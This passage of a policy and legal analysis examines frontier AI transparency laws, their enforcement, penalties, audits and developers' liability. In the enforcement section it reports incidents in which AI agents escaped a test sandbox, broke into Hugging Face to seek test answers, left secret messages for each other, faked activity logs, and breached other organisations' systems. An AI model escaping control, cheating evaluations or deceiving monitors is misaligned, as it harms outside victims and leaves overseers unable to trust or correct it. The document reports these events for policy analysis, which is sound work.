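A regulator has to know enough to choose minimum contents well, so requiring them brings back part of the problem that letting developers write their own standards avoids. The FRONTIER Act would also preempt the states' own transparency rules, so no state could require more if the federal minimums were weak.

### What developers may leave out

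Some details of a safety framework would help attackers if published. For example, if a company published the exact requests its filter fails to catch, anyone could use them to misuse the model. The Governor of California (2025) listed balancing transparency against security risks among the main recommendations of the June 2025 report.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. But nobody checks redactions before publication, and developers do not have to send the full text to the state. Readers therefore have little way of knowing whether a redaction labeled "trade secrets" covers a valuable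 method or an embarrassing test result.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would let developers redact slightly more but make their redactions much easier for officials to check. It adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to what a developer may redact, which could cover much of what a safety framework is supposed to explain. But the developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so officials could find a weakness that the public version concealed, though outside researchers could not.

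Some documents are never made public. California's public records law exempts incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use of models, because the legislature thought releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. Everyone else has to rely on the anonymised annual report, which may reveal little when only a handful of companies are large enough to be in it.

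### Whether the state can compel this speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, so a company could challenge a duty to publish a safety framework as compelled speech. How closely a court examines such a duty depends largely on what the company has to disclose.

The easiest disclosures to defend are plain facts about a company's own product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule for lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no legal fees if they lost. The advertisements had to mention that those clients might still owe court costs. Because the required statement was "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyers' services, Ohio had to show only that the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. Some lower courts have since applied the same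 lenient test to disclosures about health and safety.

The Supreme Court limited when the test applies in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and because abortion was a controversial subject. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

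Two 2024 decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, involved laws closer to SB 53. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made large social media companies report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court concluded that this forced the companies to express views on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and burdens speech no more than necessary, and found that the requirement would probably fail. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential.

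A developer could argue that a safety framework is much like the reports in *NetChoice*, because the company has to give its opinion on how its product might cause a disaster, which experts dispute, and explain what it would do about the danger. If a court agreed, the confidential summaries of internal risk would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

California has a good reply. SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and property damage, while both 2024 cases were about companies' judgements on what other people may say or see online. Much of a framework describes procedures, such as who reviews a test and how the company guards its model weights. The developer writes the document in its own words and can explain why it thinks the risk is small. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but the state would still have to show that it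 could not prevent them with a lighter burden on speech.

The duties to disclose release dates, supported languages and the basic facts of an incident look safest from legal challenge, and the Ninth Circuit contrasted the children's law with a duty to report purely factual information. The duty to summarize catastrophic risk assessments is harder to defend because the summaries involve more judgement. If a court struck it down, SB 53's severability clause should keep the other duties in force.

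Specifying what a disclosure must contain could help or hurt a law's chances in court. A test score is closer to plain fact than a general discussion of risk, so a requirement to publish one could be easier to defend. But if regulators made companies describe their policies in the government's own categories, they would invite the objection that succeeded in *X Corp.* The First Amendment also binds Congress, so the FRONTIER Act would face the same arguments. A direct order to protect model weights from theft would largely avoid them, because it regulates conduct rather than speech. A court ruling against disclosure could therefore push legislators towards stricter rules.

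## Checking and enforcing what developers disclose

Even if the disclosure laws survive a First Amendment challenge, an authority still has to find out that a company has broken them, prove it, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. California has been able to enforce its new law since January 2026, and the European Union since August. By early December, neither had announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws.

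### How an authority finds out

Anyone can spot some breaches, such as a company failing to publish a safety framework or to put out a transparency report by the day of a release. To learn what happens inside a company, the state depends on the developer's own reports, employees who come forward and outsiders who notice the effects. California's emergency office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers, as the law firm O'Melveny notes.

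The hardest test of this system so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

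According to the state, SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. An official from the emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

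The fourth category may fit the attack better than the state's answer suggests. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But a company could argue that the deception was part of the hacking, and the state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

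Other incidents took longer to come out. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company had not disclosed it. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Without deaths or injuries, SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report either incident. Even when an incident must be reported, the report goes to an office in California, and the statute does not require anyone to tell the victim.

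The reporting duties mostly did not apply, so these delays are better evidence that the definition is too narrow than of whether companies obey the duties. New York's shorter 72-hour deadline would not have helped with an incident outside the definition, and no deadline helps while the developer is unaware of the incident. The proposed FRONTIER Act looks broader. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without mentioning injury, so OpenAI would apparently have had to report the attack once it learned that its models were responsible.

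Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The EU's AI Office can ask questions without waiting for an incident report. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, since August 2026, companies have had to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Forty of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They may struggle to check companies' answers independently for now, since the European Commission does not expect its planned model evaluation centre to be running until 2027. California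 is also short of specialists. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the state's attorney general announced plans in autumn 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### Proving a breach

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), covers missing documents, prohibited statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. A missing document is easy to prove, but to prove a breach of the framework, the attorney general has to establish what the framework required and show that the company didn't follow it.

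A dispute over an OpenAI release in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to check and enforce what developers disclose. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing code, was the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said the rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them before the release.

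OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

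The attorney general would have to win both arguments. On the wording, a court might borrow from contract law, where judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. But when a law imposes penalties, judges also tend to read unclear wording in the defendant's favour, and it is unsettled which approach suits a safety framework. On the facts, the state would need experts who could show that OpenAI was wrong about its model, using tests that the company considers inconclusive. If the framework only requires the company's experts to make a judgement, showing that they judged badly may not be enough.

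The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, so no judge will decide who was right unless the attorney general sues.

OpenAI's framework is about as vague as those of other companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

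Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

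One reason for caution about the scores is that Campos, one of the graders, co-wrote the earlier proposal that the benchmark comes from. The grades also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But enforcement depends on how commitments are worded. Stelling and colleagues found that the vague ones made it hard to determine whether a company had kept them, and an attorney general would have the same difficulty. Anthropic's higher score also means that the state has more promises to hold it to.

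Companies can also change their promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies on their safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification.

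### What a violation costs

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. That is about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time in which OpenAI earns it | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 to 11 minutes | State attorney general |
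| New York RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 10 to 11 minutes; about half an hour | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act bill | $1 million per violation per day | 10 to 11 minutes for each day | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days | European Commission |

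The New York figures come from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the Act in December 2025. The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous financial year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company is well below its current annualized turnover. If turnover for that year were $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A single violation under the FRONTIER Act would have to continue for more than four years to cost as much.

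Suppose OpenAI could raise its revenue by 1% for one month by releasing a model a month early, without a safeguard that its framework promises. The company would gain about $42 million. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation under SB 53, it would come out $41 million ahead. Thirty days of fines under the FRONTIER Act would total $30 million, still less than the gain. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought it had more than about a 3% chance of paying it.

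The total fine depends on how courts count violations, which SB 53's penalty clause does not explain. If a company skipped ten promised tests, the state could argue for ten violations. If all of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control had been reportable and the company had reported none, 80 maximum fines would have come to $80 million, or 14 hours of revenue. Bad publicity and the cost of defending a lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine.

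Fixed fines are much harsher for smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer with $100 million in annual revenue could lose all of it to a single violation that continued for 100 days. The fines would be least likely to deter the companies with the most money to train powerful models. Setting fines as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, but requires a fixed alternative, like the EU's €15 million, for developers with almost no revenue.

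### What governments have done so far

The first official responses to the Hugging Face attack relied mostly on older laws. On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking. None of the fifteen came from California, New York or Illinois, the states with frontier AI statutes.

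California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's later complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In October, Duball also noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

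California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, failed to follow its own internal policies, and kept testing despite signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. Under these older laws, the state is asking for money and for a court order that OpenAI change its conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The older laws also do not require the state to show that the attack was a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the unfair-competition law lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute.

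California also has unusual leverage over OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office negotiated concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Other developers have not needed the state's cooperation in this way.

The European Commission had used its new AI law to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies by late August, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, it was examining incidents in which an OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests,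 according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

A formal request has more force than a voluntary one because the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The Commission can impose these fines before it has proved that the company managed its risks badly.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

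The Commission may find that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. Officials could still argue that the failure lay in how the companies assessed risk during internal research. They could also note that OpenAI's test included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the fifteen attorneys general distinguished from the other, "unreleased" model. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. SB 53 also has an exception for certain evaluations, though it is much narrower. Such exemptions make it easier to test dangerous abilities, but companies also remove safeguards during testing.

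### Whether compulsory disclosure changes conduct

Frontier AI laws are too new to show whether disclosure makes developers more careful. The best evidence comes from other fields, above all pollution. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law in 1986 that required American factories to report their annual releases of certain toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law sets no limit on emissions, yet reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

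Investors seem to have been one reason companies cut their emissions. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the news later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

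But other pollution laws became stricter in the same years, so disclosure cannot explain all of the improvement. Some of the reported improvement may also not have happened. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the companies' figures with readings from air monitors and found that for some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large falls that the companies had reported.

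A study of drinking water gives a cleaner comparison, because only some suppliers faced the stricter disclosure rule. From 1998, federal law required larger US water suppliers to mail customers an annual report on water quality, while smaller ones could publicise it in other ways. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) estimated that the mailing requirement cut larger Massachusetts suppliers' violations of drinking water rules by 30% to 44%.

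Under both schemes, the public could compare numbers, such as pounds of the same chemical at two factories or a water sample against a legal limit. AI safety frameworks have no such common unit, and a summary of a risk assessment may contain no comparable numbers. The evidence therefore supports requiring developers to publish standard test results more than requiring them to describe their procedures. Outsiders can also measure the air around a factory, as the air monitors did, but they cannot measure what happens inside an AI laboratory unless the company lets them in.

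### Auditors and who pays them

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it set the terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. A compulsory audit could stop a company from setting such limits.

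In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined a draft of California's SB 53 that had a section on independent third-party audits, but the final law does not require them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of whether large developers comply with their frameworks, and would send the report to the attorneys general who can sue. This would make breaches easier to find and prove.

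A compliance audit cannot make up for a weak framework, however. Company B, which promised only that senior staff would consider a model's test score, passes the audit if the minutes show that they discussed the score, and the auditor does not have to ask whether the company should release the model.

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge continuously whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. It would have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its risks, which is much harder than checking meeting minutes. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the same model.

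In both Illinois and the federal bill, the developer hires the people who check it. A strict auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one. The problem could be worse for IVOs than for ordinary accountants, because so few developers would be large enough to need an IVO that a single client could provide most of its income. Many people qualified to do the work have also worked for these companies or may want to.

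An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how they are paid. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

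The FRONTIER Act has some protections against the same problem. The Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and write conflict-of-interest rules for them, and the bill forbids material misrepresentations in their reports. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are. In Europe, the AI Office is still developing independence requirements for outside evaluators, according to the European Commission.

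None of these measures changes who picks the assessor. Congress could copy Gujarat by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a common fund that the developers finance. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector in Gujarat could take another sample from the same chimney, but a second assessor of a frontier model would need the same access to the company as the first, and there may be few qualified assessors.

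## Proving that a developer is liable for a catastrophe

If auditors and regulators miss a danger and people die, the victims' families can sue. The Trump administration would rather rely on such lawsuits than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But there are few precedents on who pays when a model causes harm, or on how careful a developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

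The imagined virus attack can show what the victims' families would have to prove. In it, an attacker gets past the filter on a model that the developer's testers had found dangerous. Suppose the attack kills 200 people instead of 80, none of whom had ever used the model. The attacker has no money, so the families sue the developer in an American court.

Plaintiffs can sue a developer for negligence, under product liability law, or under the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. They would probably make all three claims in one lawsuit, since they need to win on only one. For each claim, they must show that their account of the facts is more likely true than not.

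### Negligence

The families must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that frontier developers already owe one to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. The developer would reply that companies usually have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crimes. The families' best answer is that the company itself created the danger by releasing the model. A judge can decide whether the developer owed a duty before the families have seen any internal documents.

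Next they must prove a breach by identifying something a careful company would have done differently. Such a company might have built a better filter, kept certain virology papers out of the training data, or checked who was asking questions about viruses. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the expected harm it would have prevented. If P is the reduction in the chance of an accident and L is the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when B < P × L.

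Suppose a better filter would have cost $40 million and halved a 1% chance of such an attack. At $10 million a life, 200 deaths are a loss of $2 billion, so the filter would have prevented $10 million of expected harm. That is less than its cost, so leaving it out was not negligent. If the chance of an attack was 10%, the filter would have prevented $100 million of expected harm, and leaving it out was negligent. The verdict can therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The families could also strengthen their case by counting larger attacks that the filter might have stopped.

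Courts also tend to look at breach narrowly. Weil draws an analogy to an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects judges to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, and to leave aside whether anyone should have built such a model yet. The families will therefore struggle to prove breach if every developer's filters are weak, but they have strong evidence if a competitor's filter blocked the same requests.

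Causation may be even harder to prove, because the families have to show that their relatives would be alive if the developer had not been careless. The developer can argue that the attacker would have found the same advice in a textbook, used another company's model, or got past a better filter too.

Suppose that attackers of this kind succeed 30% of the time without the model and 50% of the time with it. Of every 50 attacks that succeed with the model, 30 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that this attack succeeded because of the model is therefore only 40%, so the families lose. If attackers without the model succeed 10% of the time, that chance is 80% and the families can win. The model must have roughly more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. The families must also show that a better filter would have stopped this attacker.

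#### The attacker's crime

The developer can next argue that the attacker's decision to commit mass murder breaks the legal link between the release and the deaths. Fertiliser makers have won with this argument. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, sued the company they believed had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb, arguing that it could have sold a form that was much harder to detonate. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, in part because the bombers' deliberate crime was the cause of the deaths. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

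The families of people killed on 11 September 2001 did better. They sued the airlines, and they sued Boeing for designing cockpit doors that hijackers could get through. In 2003, a federal judge in New York let these claims go ahead because the danger from a hijacking was foreseeable.

The virus attack looks closer to the Boeing case. A cockpit door and a biology filter are both meant to stop criminals, and the developer's own tests had revealed the danger. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now usually treat a third party's misuse as breaking the causal link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Public warnings from AI companies make that defence harder. But judges can interpret "foreseeable" flexibly to reach a result they think fair, and some have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. The families might therefore win in one state and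 lose on the same facts in another.

#### Damages and evidence

Proving the loss is easier, though the law does not compensate all of it. The families can recover lost financial support and, in many states, some compensation for the loss of the relationship. At $10 million a death, the total is $2 billion. If the outbreak also closed airports and shops for a month, those businesses would recover nothing in most courts, which generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses. A developer that paid every judgment in full could still pay much less than the attack cost society.

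| What the families must prove | Evidence they may find themselves | Evidence the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Public warnings about misuse | Internal warnings before release |
| Breach | Competitors' published practices | Test results, rejected safeguards, the reasons for releasing in May |
| Causation | Files on the attacker's computer, police findings | Full records of the attacker's conversations, tests comparing people with and without the model |
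| Foreseeable crime | Earlier attacks, expert forecasts | Reports of previous attempts to get past the filter |
| Damages | Medical records, lost earnings | Very little |

During discovery, a stage before trial, American courts can order the developer to hand over most of the evidence in the last column. But the families normally reach discovery only if their complaint already contains enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. They also need experts who can understand what the developer hands over. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warn in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about testing and safety measures at AI laboratories makes it hard to establish liability. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so even a successful case may leave later victims with no precedent.

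### Product liability

Product liability law would let the families focus on the model's design, but they would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that courts had usually not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. The developer could also argue that the attacker received only information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product.

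If the model counts as a product, the families must show that it was defective. For a design defect, many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful. The obvious candidate is a stricter filter. But a stricter filter might also block requests from a scientist working on a vaccine, so the court needs to know how many dangerous and how many useful requests it would have blocked. The developer may have measured this. If it did not, the families would need access to the model to measure it themselves.

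Other states ask whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits a claim by a chatbot user better than one on behalf of a stranger killed in an attack. In the Oklahoma City case, the court considered what the people who ordinarily buy fertiliser would expect and did not find the product defective.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of strict rules and rules close to negligence, despite its reputation for being strict. In a design case, the families would have to prove much the same thing as in negligence, because an alternative design is usually a precaution that a careful company would have taken. The parties would also dispute causation and the attacker's crime again.

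### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock in a city pays for the damage however careful it was. The families could ask the court to treat frontier AI the same way. The American Law Institute, in an influential restatement of American tort law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors".

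Training frontier models is an uncommon activity because only a few companies do it, even though many people use AI. The condition that the activity be dangerous even when "all actors" take reasonable care is harder to meet. If "all actors" includes the attacker, the attack would not have happened if everyone had taken reasonable care. A model that escapes its developer's control and causes deaths by itself fits the definition better than a model that helps a murderer.

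An Alaskan case may help the families. Thieves broke into an explosives store in the 1970s and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings over a wide area. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the state's supreme court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable despite the crime.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts rarely add new activities to the list of abnormally dangerous ones that carry strict liability, and usually refuse to apply the rule once a dangerous object has left the defendant's control. A developer that runs its model on its own computers still controls it, while one that publishes the weights does not. The rule might therefore be easier to apply to a hosted model than to open weights, although the developer of a hosted model can monitor users and cut them off.

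The families would have to argue that even a careful company could not have made the model safe. In their negligence claim, they argue that a better filter would have prevented the attack. They can make both arguments under American procedure, but a jury might not find both convincing. The developer's test results could support either argument.

### What courts have decided so far

The most useful American ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge let a product liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a company that offered AI companions. The claim was brought by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge allowed it only where it concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*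 cites the decision as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products.

The mother still had to prove a defect and causation, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury considered either question. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but it gives the families in the virus case a way to answer the encyclopedia argument. They can argue that the filter and the training were defective, whatever one thinks of the words that reached the attacker.

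A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much proof of breach matters. The radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT output, given to a journalist, that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI for several reasons, including that Walters had no evidence of what a careful company in its position would have done differently. OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT could make mistakes also helped its defence.

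*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected a similar defence, that people can check the answers for themselves. The ruling makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for its model's output, but it does not concern physical harm or a criminal who wanted the output.

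A chatbot user's family has several advantages over the families of strangers. The user's conversations show what the model did, and there may be no second person whose crime complicates causation. Complaints from thousands of other users may help prove that the company knew of the problem. Weil adds that a company has a commercial reason to protect users, but not strangers, because users can leave for a competitor. But a user has accepted terms of service that may limit lawsuits, and the company can blame the user's own choices.

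A lawsuit that the estate of Suzanne Adams filed against OpenAI in December 2025 is closer to the virus case, because Adams was not the chatbot's user. Her son killed her and himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. But the alleged danger was still how the chatbot treated its user, whereas in the virus case the model did what its user wanted.

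### Bills that would lighten the burden

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill of July 2026 would help the 200 families most. It declares developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, so the families would not have to persuade a judge of that. They would also meet the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm, because more than 100 people died. They would not have to prove negligence or a defect. If one frontier developer had trained the model and another had fine-tuned it, the families could collect full damages from either company, and the two would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay instead.

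The families would still have to prove causation. The bill covers harm "caused by" a frontier model but doesn't explain what that means when a criminal used the model. It prevents a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but it has no similar clause on criminal misuse, so a developer could still argue that the attacker alone caused the deaths. A state adopting the bill could fix this by adding one sentence.

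Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a companion bill that states could adopt to classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It also lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective. The institute argues for the bill in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), saying that courts are unsure how to classify models and that developers take advantage of this uncertainty.

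Congress could settle the same question nationally. Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat every AI system as a product, with no minimum for training compute or deaths. Anyone harmed could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a system's design, so a developer could not easily dismiss a system's dangerous knowledge of viruses as an accident of training.

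Under the last kind of claim, strict liability, the developer is liable for a defect even if it took all possible care. This also covers products misused in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", which would help the families hold the developer liable despite the attacker's crime. But they would still have to prove a defect. Claims over careless design normally require proof of a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill doesn't define this term. The bill is also unclear on whether strict claims require proof of an alternative design.

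The LEAD Act would also let a court infer a defect from the circumstances when defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. That could help people whose AI system crashes a car, but it would do less for victims of the first AI-assisted virus attack, because nobody could say what ordinarily causes such an event. According to the senators' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm happened before it became law. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains the same four kinds of claim.

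On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which addresses harm that developers' agents cause, according to her announcement in Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue. Under the draft, a developer would be responsible even if it took reasonable care (Stanciuc).

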